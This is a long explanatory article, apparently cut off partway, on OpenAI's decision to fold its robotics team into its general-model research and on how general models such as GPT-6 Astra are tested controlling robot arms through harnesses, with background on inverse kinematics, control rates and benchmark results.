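# OpenAI's November 2026 bet that general-purpose models, not dedicated robot models, should run robots

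## What OpenAI changed, and how AI models control robots

In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, confirmed that it had dissolved its stand-alone robotics team and moved the team's researchers into the group that builds its main AI models. The company said its general models, which it trains for language, images, code and computer use, had turned out to work on robots as well. The leading example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the humanoid maker Figure are still building models specifically for robots. Whether OpenAI has chosen well depends on how much of a robot's skill can come from general training, and how much of the control of a robot's arm a large and rather slow model can handle.

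### The reorganisation

OpenAI has disbanded its robotics team and divided the staff between research and product. Shao (2026) reported the change in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, published in *Fortune* on 13 November, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it. The robotics researchers joined the main research organisation, under chief research officer Mark Chen. The applied robotics and hardware staff joined Applied, a larger division that reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The change was so recent that OpenAI was still on the floor plan for CoRL, an academic robotics conference held in Austin the same week, but its booth, number 208, was empty.

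OpenAI describes the move as a way to speed up its robotics work. It is still hiring for that work. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) quotes OpenAI engineer David Schnurr, who pointed to 15 open robotics posts, though the company had more than 800 openings in total.

OpenAI is also keeping its plan for a humanoid robot, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, wants to show in public for the first time in 2027. The robot would go to factories and data centres first and possibly to private homes later, as גינזבורג wrote in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (2026) for the Israeli news site ynet. Altman considers the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body, according to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026). If he is right, the November decision gives the harder part of the project to the people who build general models. Hardware work continues under Brockman.

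### OpenAI's earlier robotics work

OpenAI's research plans in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, included a robot that could do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a history of the company's robotics work for the Chinese site Huxiu. The early team relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they work and gradually shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. This process is slow on real hardware and breaks things, so the team ran it in simulation. By 2018 the team had a five-fingered mechanical hand that could turn a block to a chosen orientation. In October 2019 the same hand solved a Rubik's Cube.

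In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's control software only in simulation and then ran it on the physical hand. No simulator matches reality, because nobody can measure the friction and elasticity of a cube and a set of artificial fingers well enough. The team therefore varied the simulated world, as OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) explains. Training began in a single fixed environment. Whenever the neural network reached a set level of performance, the software widened the range of cube sizes, masses and frictions, and training resumed. A network that works in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations has a fair chance of working on the physical hand. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* puts the total simulated practice at 13,000 years.

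On the real hand, the system solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the maximum. The software was new, but it controlled a hand whose design was 15 years old.

OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, but the public learned of it only in July 2021, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. (Some later accounts date the closure to 2021.) He blamed a shortage of data, saying that OpenAI made great progress in fields where data was plentiful. The robotics team had expected to go very far with data generated by its own systems. By 2021, Zaremba believed that pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large, general dataset, was a hundred times more efficient way to make models intelligent. He still thought the team's approach was sound, and said that a company devoted to robots would probably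 have continued. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that he thought work might resume once video models were powerful enough, although he warned that they need far more computing power than text models.

Altman puts more weight on timing and hardware. "We started robots too early," he told Bill Gates in an interview quoted in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024). He said bad simulators and breaking tendons (the cables that pull a robot hand's fingers) had distracted the company from its other work. OpenAI came to think that it needed intelligence and cognition first and could adapt them to physical tasks afterwards. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), he said more bluntly that the company dropped robotics when it started on GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The order he described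 to Gates, general ability before robot bodies, is close to the reasoning behind the 2026 reorganisation.

OpenAI returned to robotics by backing companies that make robots. In March 2023 it led a funding round for 1X, a Norwegian robot maker. In February 2024 it joined a $675 million round for Figure, a Californian start-up, and agreed to build specialised AI models for Figure's humanoids. "We've always planned to come back to robotics," the company said at the time, in a statement quoted by The Robot Report. By May it was hiring a research engineer to train models for its "partners' robots" (Oitzman, 2024, *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*).

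Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, ended the partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, after a year. He wrote that language models were getting smarter but also interchangeable, and had become the smallest part of Figure's problem. The much harder part was designing models for "high rate robot control" (The Decoder, *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI*, 2025). He also argued that a robot maker can't outsource its AI, just as it can't outsource its hardware. Figure then released its own model, Helix.

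OpenAI meanwhile assembled its own robotics team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*, it advertised for people to train robots by simulation and by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the movements. Shao dates the team to 2024, while The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates it to January 2025; the gap probably reflects the shift from serving partners to building machines in-house. Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware engineer who had worked at Apple and Meta, joined in November 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware, and resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon. The company also considered spinning off the robotics business so that it could raise outside money. City AM's *OpenAI listing plans hit as Altman scraps robotics spin-off idea* reports that OpenAI dropped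 the idea because the new unit would probably have stayed on its books anyway.

On 31 May 2026 Altman announced that "OpenAI Robotics" was hiring for 19 posts. He said the team had grown out of research on simulating the world under Aditya Ramesh. That programme had also absorbed the staff of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after the company shut the Sora app. In the near term the team's robots would help skilled workers build infrastructure, and in the long term everyone would have a personal robot. Zaremba's route back to robotics through video models had, in effect, become the plan. As late as September the company was offering base salaries of up to $500,000 for some robotics jobs, and it already had about 100 people collecting robot data in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). News that the team was being disbanded came 166 days after Altman's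 post. OpenAI had abandoned its robotics research in 2020, but this time it kept the research and the robot and decided that they didn't need a separate team.

### From a camera image to a moving arm

Readers need some idea of what happens when a robot moves to understand Adcock's remark about "high rate" control. Suppose a person asks a robot arm at a kitchen counter to put a cup on a shelf.

The hand or gripper at the end of the arm is called the end effector. A chain of joints, each with a motor, connects it to the robot's base. The robot's cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints measure their current angles. Roboticists call whatever turns this information into the robot's next action a policy. The policy runs repeatedly until the cup is on the shelf. In symbols, a = π(o), where π is the policy, o is the observation and a is the action. A policy can be a page of hand-written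 rules or a neural network with billions of parameters, and it may also use earlier observations and an instruction in words.

An action can take several forms. The policy may output joint angles directly, but often it outputs a target for the end effector, such as "move the gripper to a point 40 centimetres forward and 30 centimetres up, and keep it level". Such targets are easy for people and for models trained on text and pictures to work with, but the motors need joint angles. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that converts the target into those angles.

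A flat arm with two joints shows how it works. Let the upper arm have length p and the forearm length q, and let d be the distance from the shoulder to the target. The law of cosines gives the bend at the elbow, θ, where zero means a straight arm:

cos θ = (d² − p² − q²) / (2pq)

Suppose the upper arm is 0.4 metres long, the forearm is 0.3 metres long, and the target is 0.4 metres in front of the shoulder and 0.3 metres above it. The distance d is then 0.5 metres, the numerator is zero, and the elbow must bend by 90 degrees. It can bend either way and still put the hand on the target. In the first solution, the upper arm is horizontal and the forearm points straight up. In the second, the upper arm rises at about 74 degrees and the forearm reaches forward and slightly down. If the target is just above a shelf board, the first solution drives the forearm up through the board, and only the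 second reaches in from the front.

Real arms commonly have six or seven joints, because the hand needs a position in three dimensions and an orientation in three more (a full cup has to stay upright). With seven joints, there are usually infinitely many combinations of joint angles that put the hand in the same position and orientation, and standard software picks one within the joints' limits. So a policy that outputs only hand positions leaves much of the geometry to conventional code. The policy still has to determine where the cup is, how to grip it, which way to approach and when to let go.

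Speed also matters. The control rate is the number of commands a robot receives per second, in hertz. At 50 hertz, a new command arrives every 20 milliseconds, and a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 4 millimetres between commands. If the policy needs two seconds for each decision, the same hand would travel 40 centimetres between decisions, so it must either stop and wait or move without correction. Stopping and waiting may be good enough for an empty cup on an uncluttered counter. But a cup that slips from the fingers falls 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, too fast for such a policy to catch it.

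The control rate can be higher than the rate at which a model observes the scene. Many policies output a short series of actions each time they run, and the robot carries out that series while the model computes the next one. This makes the motion smoother but doesn't help the robot react sooner when the cup moves. At a lower level, each motor has its own simple feedback loop, which holds the joint at the commanded angle and typically runs hundreds of times per second or faster.

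### The slow planner and the fast controller

A common way to deal with the problem of time is to divide the work between two systems. A slow planner uses the request and its view of the kitchen to choose the steps, such as moving a plate out of the way before putting the clean cup on the middle shelf. A fast controller then carries out each step, adjusting the fingers as the cup shifts. Roboticists often call the planner "System 2" and the controller "System 1", terms from psychology that Daniel Kahneman popularized for deliberate reasoning and quick, automatic responses.

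OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand was an early and unusually clean example. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the sequence of face rotations, and the neural network learned only to carry them out with the fingers. The hand's 60% success rate therefore measures how well the system saw and handled the cube, not how well it solved the puzzle. But nobody has an algorithm for tidying kitchens, so the planner's job with the cup is hard as well.

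In a robot of this kind, the controller is usually a smaller policy that has been trained on robot data or in simulation and can run at high speed. The planner may be a general model. If the planner sends an instruction such as "pick up the blue cup", it leaves every detail of the grasp to the controller, and a more capable planner will not help much if the controller has never learned to handle thin glass. More detailed instructions give the planner more influence, but it has to send them more often.

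The alternative is direct control, in which the general model chooses every movement target itself, with no trained robot policy between it and the robot. The model still doesn't set the currents in the motors. Inverse kinematics converts its targets into joint angles, and the motors' feedback loops carry out the movement.

### Kinds of model, and how to read a test

In this debate, a general model is a large model trained for language, images, code and computer use, but not specifically to produce robot movements. Its training data may well include text about robots and pictures of them. The main example is GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in November 2026.

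A robot model, or robot foundation model, learns from robot data to output robot actions. The two main designs are the vision-language-action model (VLA) and the world action model (WAM). To make a VLA, developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. It takes in a camera image and the words "put the cup on the shelf" and returns the next few actions. A WAM predicts future images of the scene together with the actions that lead to them. For the cup, it would generate a short video, in some compressed form, of the hand closing and lifting, along with the commands to produce that motion. Developers hope that a model learns some physics by learning to predict what a push or a grasp will do. OpenAI was interested in Sora as a starting point for robots for much the same reason.

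A general model cannot control a robot by itself. It needs a harness, the software that passes it camera images, offers it tools (such as a command that moves the gripper to given coordinates), keeps a memory of what it has tried and sets the rules for acting. In one harness, the model may receive a single image and choose a single movement, while another lets it write and run programs, measure distances and get a new image after each step. Any result for "GPT-6 Astra on a robot" therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and the same model may score differently in a different harness.

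Tests also differ in how much help the model gets beforehand. In a zero-shot test, the model attempts a task without having seen examples of it or trained on it. With in-context learning, the model receives examples at run time, such as a record of an arm placing three other cups, but its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Further training on cups, a third kind of help, would change the weights. "Zero-shot" describes only the model's experience with the task being tested. A VLA tested zero-shot in a new kitchen may have seen thousands of hours of robot-arm recordings, while a general model in the same test may have seen none.

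The usual measure of performance is the success rate, the share of attempts that meet a test's full success condition. If a robot carries a cup to a shelf but sets it down so close to the edge that it falls, the attempt fails. Some tests give partial credit for completed stages, which can produce a much higher score on the same attempts, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. Most tests also set a step budget, the number of actions allowed per attempt, so a cautious policy can fail even if it would have succeeded with more steps.

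The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. Seven successes in ten tries is a 70% success rate, but by a standard statistical calculation that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 tries, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 78%. Simulators can run many trials with little effort, but with a real robot somebody has to reset the scene after each trial, for example by putting a cup back.

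Long tasks are harder than short ones because each stage adds a chance of failure. A robot that completes each stage 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will complete five stages in a row only about 77% of the time. A policy that detects its failures and retries can do much better, so a model that reasons well may have an advantage on long tasks even if its individual movements are clumsy.

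### Three answers to the same problem

With its reorganisation, OpenAI is betting on general models alone. The bet is that the understanding that lets a model write software and interpret photographs will also let it operate a robot arm, given a suitable harness, and that each new general model will control robots better without a separate research programme. In its pure form, the position is that the general model controls the robot directly.

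Supporters of dedicated robot models think that models have to learn contact, force and timing from robots. They can also point out that general models need time to process each request and, when they run in the cloud, a constant internet connection, while a compact specialised model can run on the robot's own computer (Коммерсантъ, *OpenAI расформировала команду робототехники*, 2026). Adcock's 2025 complaint also supports their case. After the reorganisation, people in the robotics industry told 宋 that GPT had proved helpful for robots but was still a long way from replacing robot models.

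In the combined approach, a general model plans, watches and corrects, while a trained controller moves the hand. Supporters of this approach can accept most of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra's understanding of a scene and still deny that it should choose every movement. If OpenAI adopted it, someone in Chen's or Brockman's organisation would still need robot data or a good simulator to train the controller.

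## OpenAI's case for general models

An OpenAI spokesperson told *Fortune* that at the start of 2026 the company's researchers assumed the best way to make progress on robots was to build on video models such as Sora. OpenAI had since found that it could apply GPT-6 Astra and other general models directly to robotics, the spokesperson said, and this finding prompted the reorganisation. At the end of May Altman was still tying the robotics team to research on simulating the world, and *Fortune* broke the news of the reorganisation only ten weeks after Astra's release.

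### Why video seemed the natural route

To generate a convincing clip of a hand letting go of a cup, a model has to show the cup falling at about the right speed. If the cup rolls behind a kettle, it has to come out on the other side. The model learns these regularities, many of which a robot also needs, from an enormous amount of video rather than from explicit programming. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with three of Sora's developers, the hosts introduce Sora as a step towards "internal world simulators". One speaker looks forward to copies of the user that do tasks inside Sora and report back to the physical world.

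Video also offered a way around the shortage of data that had ended OpenAI's first robotics programme. Robot data is slow to produce. According to 凤凰网, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory work in three shifts, steering robot arms through jobs such as folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. They began by putting rubber ducks in cups. Videos of people doing housework already exist in vast numbers.

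But a clip shows only how a hand moved. It contains no joint angles or motor commands, and no record of how hard the fingers pressed, so a video model can't run a robot as it stands. OpenAI's roadmap therefore had a second stage, as 宋 describes it. The video model would first acquire a feel for physics, and the researchers would then distil this into a robot policy, which means training a second model to reproduce the useful part of what the first has learned. (World action models are a related idea, which other companies are pursuing.)

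OpenAI also had to divide its computing power between Sora and the GPT models. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series and said that pursuing both was very hard for OpenAI. He said the Sora research would continue in the context of robotics. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI* adds that it would continue on a smaller scale and without consumer products. Brockman was by then convinced that the GPT models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. OpenAI was therefore developing a second kind of model largely for robots, and it had much less reason to continue once a GPT model could move a robot arm.

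### From better general models to better robots

OpenAI launched Astra as a model for operating computers. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the launch material included 3D models Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and that this spatial skill made people wonder about its use in robotics. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt the painting was remarkably good.

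This order of events supports OpenAI's case because the company appears to have gained robot skill as a by-product of other work. The support would be weaker if Astra's training data included robot recordings, which OpenAI had been collecting since 2025.

The argument is roughly as follows. General models improve quickly, and part of each improvement carries over to robots. A separate robotics effort repeats work the main research group is already doing, but with less computing power, so its models fall behind. The robotics researchers are therefore more useful in the main group.

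Few people in robotics would dispute that general models improve quickly, but until this autumn there was good reason to doubt that the improvement carried over to robots. Xu Huazhe, who teaches at Tsinghua University and founded a robotics company, tested Astra on the day it became available. According to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), he said that after earlier model upgrades, robots still couldn't do the things they had failed at before, whereas the change with Astra was different in kind. There is some sign that the gains are continuing. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's average success rate on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test of robot manipulation. That increase supports OpenAI's argument only if it came from general training and not from practice on similar robot tasks, and two or three releases are weak evidence of a trend.

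The claim about duplicated work is partly true, because a robot model has to recognise a cup and understand a sentence, and general models already do both. But the developers of a VLA get those abilities from the model they start with, and they can start again from a better one when it appears. How much work a separate team repeats therefore depends on how it builds its models. OpenAI's Sora route would have repeated a great deal, because it required a second large model of a different design.

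OpenAI's bet depends most on the prediction that separate robot models will fall behind. Shen Yujun, chief scientist of Ant Group's robotics company, offered a precedent at a conference in Shanghai in September. He said that two or three years ago, many companies specialised in further training other companies' language models. Then the underlying models improved from a mark of 60 to 90, and much of that work became pointless. Zhu Zheng, a cofounder of the Chinese start-up GigaAI, thought language-model companies might well swallow the robotics and world-model companies too, and gave the latter only one or two years (虎嗅网 reports both remarks).

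The precedent is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because robot models are also improving and inherit some of the progress in general models. The outcome depends on whether each new release improves a general model's performance on robot tasks more than a better starting point and new robot data improve a robot model's. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of model on the same tasks over several releases, preferably on real robots.

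Even if OpenAI is right on all these points, closing the separate team is a management judgement. Somebody still has to build harnesses, run trials on hardware and work out why grasps fail, and a stand-alone team could do that work with Astra as its model. Moving the researchers makes most sense if they can now influence how OpenAI trains the next general model, which they could hardly do from a separate team.

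### "No longer a special problem"

Guanya Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, had heard about the reorganisation before *Fortune* reported it. He told Shao that he would read it as a signal that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". He thought the company probably treats robotics as a downstream application of general intelligence, much as one model now powers specialised tools for coding, legal work and finance. Shao thought OpenAI's own answer seemed to confirm Shi's interpretation.

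A legal assistant and a coding assistant can use the same model with different instructions, documents and software around it. On this view, a robot arm is one more tool, and the harness plays the same role for it that a code editor plays for a coding assistant. Unlike a coding assistant, though, a robot may drop something if the model takes a minute to respond, and its mistakes may be harder to undo.

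Another difference is that general models are good at code partly because their developers train them on enormous amounts of it. If robotics is to follow coding, the obvious step is to add robot data to the general model's training, and the comparison gives no reason to think a model can do without such data. Russ Tedrake of MIT makes the related point that companies with robots on factory floors collect physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

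Michelle Fradin of OpenAI objected to the word "disbanded". She wrote that the company had merged the team and that the aim was to make its next core models better at robotics. If the robotics researchers bring their recordings, tests and hardware experience into the training of the core models, OpenAI is still training for robotics but no longer building separate robot models. Its future "general" models would then be general in a wider sense than Astra, because their training would include robot control. The stated aim also implies that Astra isn't yet good enough at robotics.

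OpenAI also left open whether general models should choose a robot's every movement. It said that they can be "directly applied" to robotics, which could also describe a general model that plans the work for a trained controller. Several reports make the stronger claim. 凤凰网 writes that the models showed an ability to control robots directly, and Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026), summarising The Decoder, attributes much the same view to OpenAI. 钟 reports that OpenAI's David Schnurr didn't reply when somebody on X asked whether the company really meant to give Astra physical control. The day after the news broke, OpenAI was still advertising for engineers to work on robot control software and on computers that sit inside the robot, whom it would need less if it expected to run everything from a data centre.

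### Supporters outside OpenAI

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has made stronger public claims than OpenAI has. On 12 October he said that Unitree had connected GPT-6 to its robots and that the results had exceeded its expectations. He also said his biggest mistake of the past decade and more was not believing in AI enough. Ten days later he showed a Unitree robot using GPT-6 to copy a painting, changing colours and washing its brushes as it worked. Wang stressed that his team had neither trained the model for the task nor written complicated motion programs. According to 虎嗅网, he thinks robots may be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7 could completely solve the problem of robot intelligence.

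Wang has an interest here, since Unitree is known for robot bodies and would gain if it could rent an excellent model from another company. But he has also acknowledged the limits. On 5 November he said that the best models understand and plan well, but that jobs such as plugging parts together still tend to fail in the last few millimetres. Unitree also continues to train its own robot model, on about 2,500 hours of data from real robots (凤凰网). This is a sensible hedge, since Wang expects general models to win but doesn't know when.

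Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, put the position in more technical terms, telling Williams that it was "totally possible to have one large model" that both reasons very well and produces very good actions. His claim is about how many models a robot needs and doesn't specify the training data. A single model trained on text, code and millions of robot movements would satisfy both him and Fradin, but it wouldn't show that robot data had become unnecessary.

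Zhang's view is a minority one, though a large minority of researchers may hold something similar. At IROS, a robotics conference held in Pittsburgh around the start of October, somebody polled more than 100 researchers about what the new models meant for the field. About a third said that robotics research was over, according to the investor Chen Zhe in 虎嗅网. The largest group regarded large models as a tool. The poll was informal and taken a month after a startling release, so it mostly measures the mood at the time, but it shows that OpenAI's bet is within the range of professional opinion.

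### The financial explanation

OpenAI also had reasons to save money. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it was trying to close a funding round and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Management had already ordered staff to give up "side quests". Shao attributes the phrase to Altman and dates it to 2025, while Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, used it to staff in March 2026. Both may have said it. OpenAI then dropped Sora and combined ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface in one product organisation under Brockman. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* connects this reorganisation with the planned listing. On this reading, robotics was the next separate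 project to be cut, and Astra gave OpenAI a respectable reason to cut it.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. In the month of Simo's message, OpenAI signed for 200,000 square feet of space in the San Francisco Bay Area for its robotics business (虎嗅网). Between May and September, the number of robotics jobs it advertised rose from 11 to 27, and it was planning a second data laboratory in Richmond, California (凤凰网). Robotics kept growing for at least six months after the order to drop side quests, and it lost its separate team only after Astra.

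Closing the team wouldn't save much in salaries either. Even at the top base salary of $500,000, the 27 posts advertised in September would have cost $13.5 million a year, or about 0.1% of one quarter's loss. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people the reorganisation affected (Radar Digital, *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers*, 2026), but it kept the researchers and continued to hire. The larger savings would come from computing power, if OpenAI no longer has to train a big video model as a foundation for robots.

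OpenAI can make that saving only if general models work on robots, so the two explanations are hard to separate. 宋 thinks both played a part, because Astra gave OpenAI grounds to reconsider the separate team and the losses made the question more urgent. This seems the most likely account. Google DeepMind provides some evidence for the financial part. It also has a strong general model, but it belongs to a very profitable company and still trains separate models for robot movement, so the technical results alone evidently aren't enough reason to stop.

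OpenAI's later conduct should show which motive was stronger. If the technical finding drove the decision, robotics should get at least as much computing power as before, and OpenAI should begin to test its new general models on robots routinely and publish the results. If the motive was mainly financial, researchers will move to other projects, vacancies will be withdrawn unfilled, and the humanoid demonstration planned for 2027 will be delayed or scaled back. By mid-November OpenAI hadn't published the budget or the division of staff and computing power, or said what would happen to the data laboratory or the prototype robots, according to 凤凰网. Schnurr counted 15 open posts in November, fewer than the 27 in September, but OpenAI may have filled some of them, and the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

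What happens to the laboratory will be harder to interpret. OpenAI might close it to save money, or because it has decided that general training is enough. If OpenAI keeps it open and trains its core models on the recordings, that would fit Fradin's description of a merger and mean that OpenAI still thinks its general models have something to learn from robots.

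## How a general model moves a robot without robot training

Researchers have connected GPT-6 Astra to robots in two main ways, neither of which changes the model's weights. In the first, the model looks at the scene, specifies a position for the robot's hand, waits for the arm to get there and looks again. In the second, the model writes a program that controls the robot, analyzes what went wrong when the program ran, and fixes the code.

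### One movement at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used the first method to test Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. At the start of each attempt, the model receives the task instruction, an outline of how RoboDojo scores the task, some general advice, and a description of the robot that includes the directions of the coordinate axes, the height of the table and the reach of the arms. It does not receive a list of movements to make.

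After that the model works in turns. At the start of each turn it receives three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also receives 14 numbers, seven for each gripper: three for position in metres, three for orientation in degrees and one for how far the gripper is open, from 0 (closed) to 1. The model is given the 12 joint angles too but can't command them. It keeps the text of all earlier turns and the images from the last two.

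The model must respond with one of two calls. The call move_eef (short for "move end effector") sets new values for any of the 14 numbers and leaves the others as they are. The call give_up ends the attempt. The harness has no "pick up" or "place" command, because either would do part of the task for the model.

Conventional software, with no learned parts, then checks the target. If the target is outside the permitted range or the arm can't reach it, the software returns an error and the robot stays still. Otherwise, the software plans a path in joint angles, which the arm follows at 25 commands per second. If the gripper needs to open or close, it does so after the arm has moved. On the next turn, the model receives new images, new numbers and the arrival error, which is the distance between the requested position and the one the gripper reached.

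An attempt can use at most 100 model calls, including rejected ones. RoboDojo's own step budget also applies, and longer movements use more of it.

In this example, which uses invented coordinates, the instruction is to lift a cup. In this harness, x runs from left to right, y runs away from the robot and z is height, all in metres. The right gripper starts open at x = 0.30, y = −0.45, z = 1.05. Astra estimates from the images that the cup is at about x = 0.22, y = −0.18, and its first call would move the gripper there at a height of 0.65. The software rejects the call because the lowest permitted height is 0.70. Astra's second call changes the height to 0.95. The gripper must travel 8 centimetres left, 27 forward and 10 down, about 30 centimetres in a straight line. If that takes two seconds, the arm receives 50 commands on the way.

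In the next turn, the arrival error is 8 millimetres, but the wrist camera shows the cup 3 centimetres to the left of the fingers. The arm went almost exactly where Astra sent it, but Astra's estimate of the cup's position was wrong. Only the images can reveal that kind of mistake. Astra corrects x to 0.19, lowers the gripper, closes it and lifts, which brings the total to six calls.

The conversion software alone does not explain Astra's results. With the same harness, the older GPT-5.5 averaged a success rate below 1% on RoboDojo, compared with about 22% for Astra.

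### Commands for the hand and commands for the joints

In principle, the model could set the joint angles itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large evaluation by a group calling itself the Joint Research Team, compared several command formats on RoboDojo, using a different harness from Zhang's. The table also shows how many tokens each format used. Tokens are the small units of text and image data that a model processes, and they are the main factor in its running cost.

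| What Astra produced at each decision | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One target position for the hand | 15.56% | 2.56 |
| One direction and distance for the hand | 18.06% | 1.91 |
| Joint angles | 9.72% | 1.12 |
| Four hand targets in a row | 11.39% | 0.44 |
| One to four hand targets, as Astra chose | 20.00% | 1.15 |

Joint angles did worst. The team suspects a gap between how such models reason and robots' lowest-level commands. That explanation fits the geometry of an arm. A photograph shows where a cup is but not the right angle for an elbow, which depends on the angles of all the other joints. If the hand is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves it by about a centimetre, and each further joint adds its own error. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles for a given hand position exactly and almost instantly, so a harness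 gains nothing by leaving that calculation to the model.

Directions beat absolute positions by only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The results for longer sequences are more useful. When Astra had to commit to four movements before looking again, it used 83% fewer tokens than with single targets but succeeded less often. When it could choose the length of each sequence, it used less than half the tokens and had the highest success rate in the table. This makes sense if the need for feedback varies within a task. Astra could move the arm across empty space without checking, but would need to look again in the last few centimetres before a grasp.

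### What the model has to work out from images

In Zhang's harness the model gets no depth measurements. A point in a photograph gives a direction from the camera but not a distance, so the cup could be anywhere along a line. The model can narrow down the position using the known height of the table and a second line from another camera. It also has to estimate the cup's size and orientation, identify obstacles, and tell without a force sensor whether the fingers are holding anything. In one run Astra noted that the gripper had closed against a pair of scissors instead of shutting completely, and it first lifted them a few millimetres to check its grip.

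*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the missing depth matters. Astra made ten attempts at each of four difficult simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark under every condition. With colour images alone, it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts. The rate rose to 60% when Astra also received the camera parameters, which describe the camera's lens and position, and to 67.5% when it received an exact depth map of the scene instead of the camera parameters. The best and worst conditions differ by only eight successes (27 and 19 out of 40), so the order of the conditions is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

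In another condition, Astra had to write down its depth estimates before acting. The researchers compared three examples with the true values and found average errors of 1.9, 3.4 and 3.8 centimetres. Errors this large matter little when the hand is crossing open space, but they can make it miss a drawer handle. In a drawer task without depth information, Astra moved too far towards the handle and drove the arm into the corner of the cabinet.

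A tool that returned the exact coordinates of any point Astra selected in an image gave a success rate of 60%, no better than camera parameters alone. Astra still had to pick useful points and work out the free space between them, whereas a depth map shows the whole scene at once. Even with the depth map, about a third of the attempts failed, so these tasks must also have been difficult for other reasons.

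Touch made a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra 100 attempts per condition on five simulated tasks from UniVTAC, a benchmark for robots with touch sensors in their fingers. Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with colour images alone, 30% when it also received raw images from the touch sensors, and 50% when it received the forces as text, with a number for each direction. Adding the sensor images to the text did not help further (48%). While inserting an HDMI plug, for example, Astra interpreted rising vertical forces as a sign that the plug was blocked, corrected its position and resumed once the forces had dropped.

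This result is relevant to the claim that models must learn from robots how to handle contact. Astra used force readings well without any training for the test, as long as they came in a form it could read. But it still failed half the time, and it could respond to a force only at its next decision.

Sometimes a second camera view is the better remedy. When a tube in one gripper hid the rack it was meant for, Astra moved the other arm so that its wrist camera could see the rack. Zhang's prompt had recommended using an idle camera this way. The Joint Research Team saw similar behaviour on real robots that had to put a flower in a vase. With a single arm, the wrist camera never saw the mouth of the vase and the flower fell beside it, but with two arms, Astra moved the free one until its camera could see the opening, and the flower went in. The team points out that people who steer robots remotely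 usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings contain few such movements for a robot model to imitate. This is an attractive argument for general models, but here it rests on two examples from different robots.

### Interfering with the controls

If the model uses what it sees after each movement, it should be able to cope when the controls behave unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simple task, lifting a named object at least 10 centimetres. They used eight layouts that Astra had already solved, so the score without interference was eight out of eight by design. Overall, Astra solved 42 of the task's 50 layouts. They then changed what Astra saw or how the arm moved, without explaining the change, and ran each layout once per condition.

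Astra still solved all eight layouts when the software flipped every image upside down. Mirroring the images left to right reduced the score to six, as did removing the head camera. With only the right wrist camera, Astra solved three. It solved three when the software shifted every movement by a random amount, 10 centimetres on average, and four when the software reversed the sign of all three position axes.

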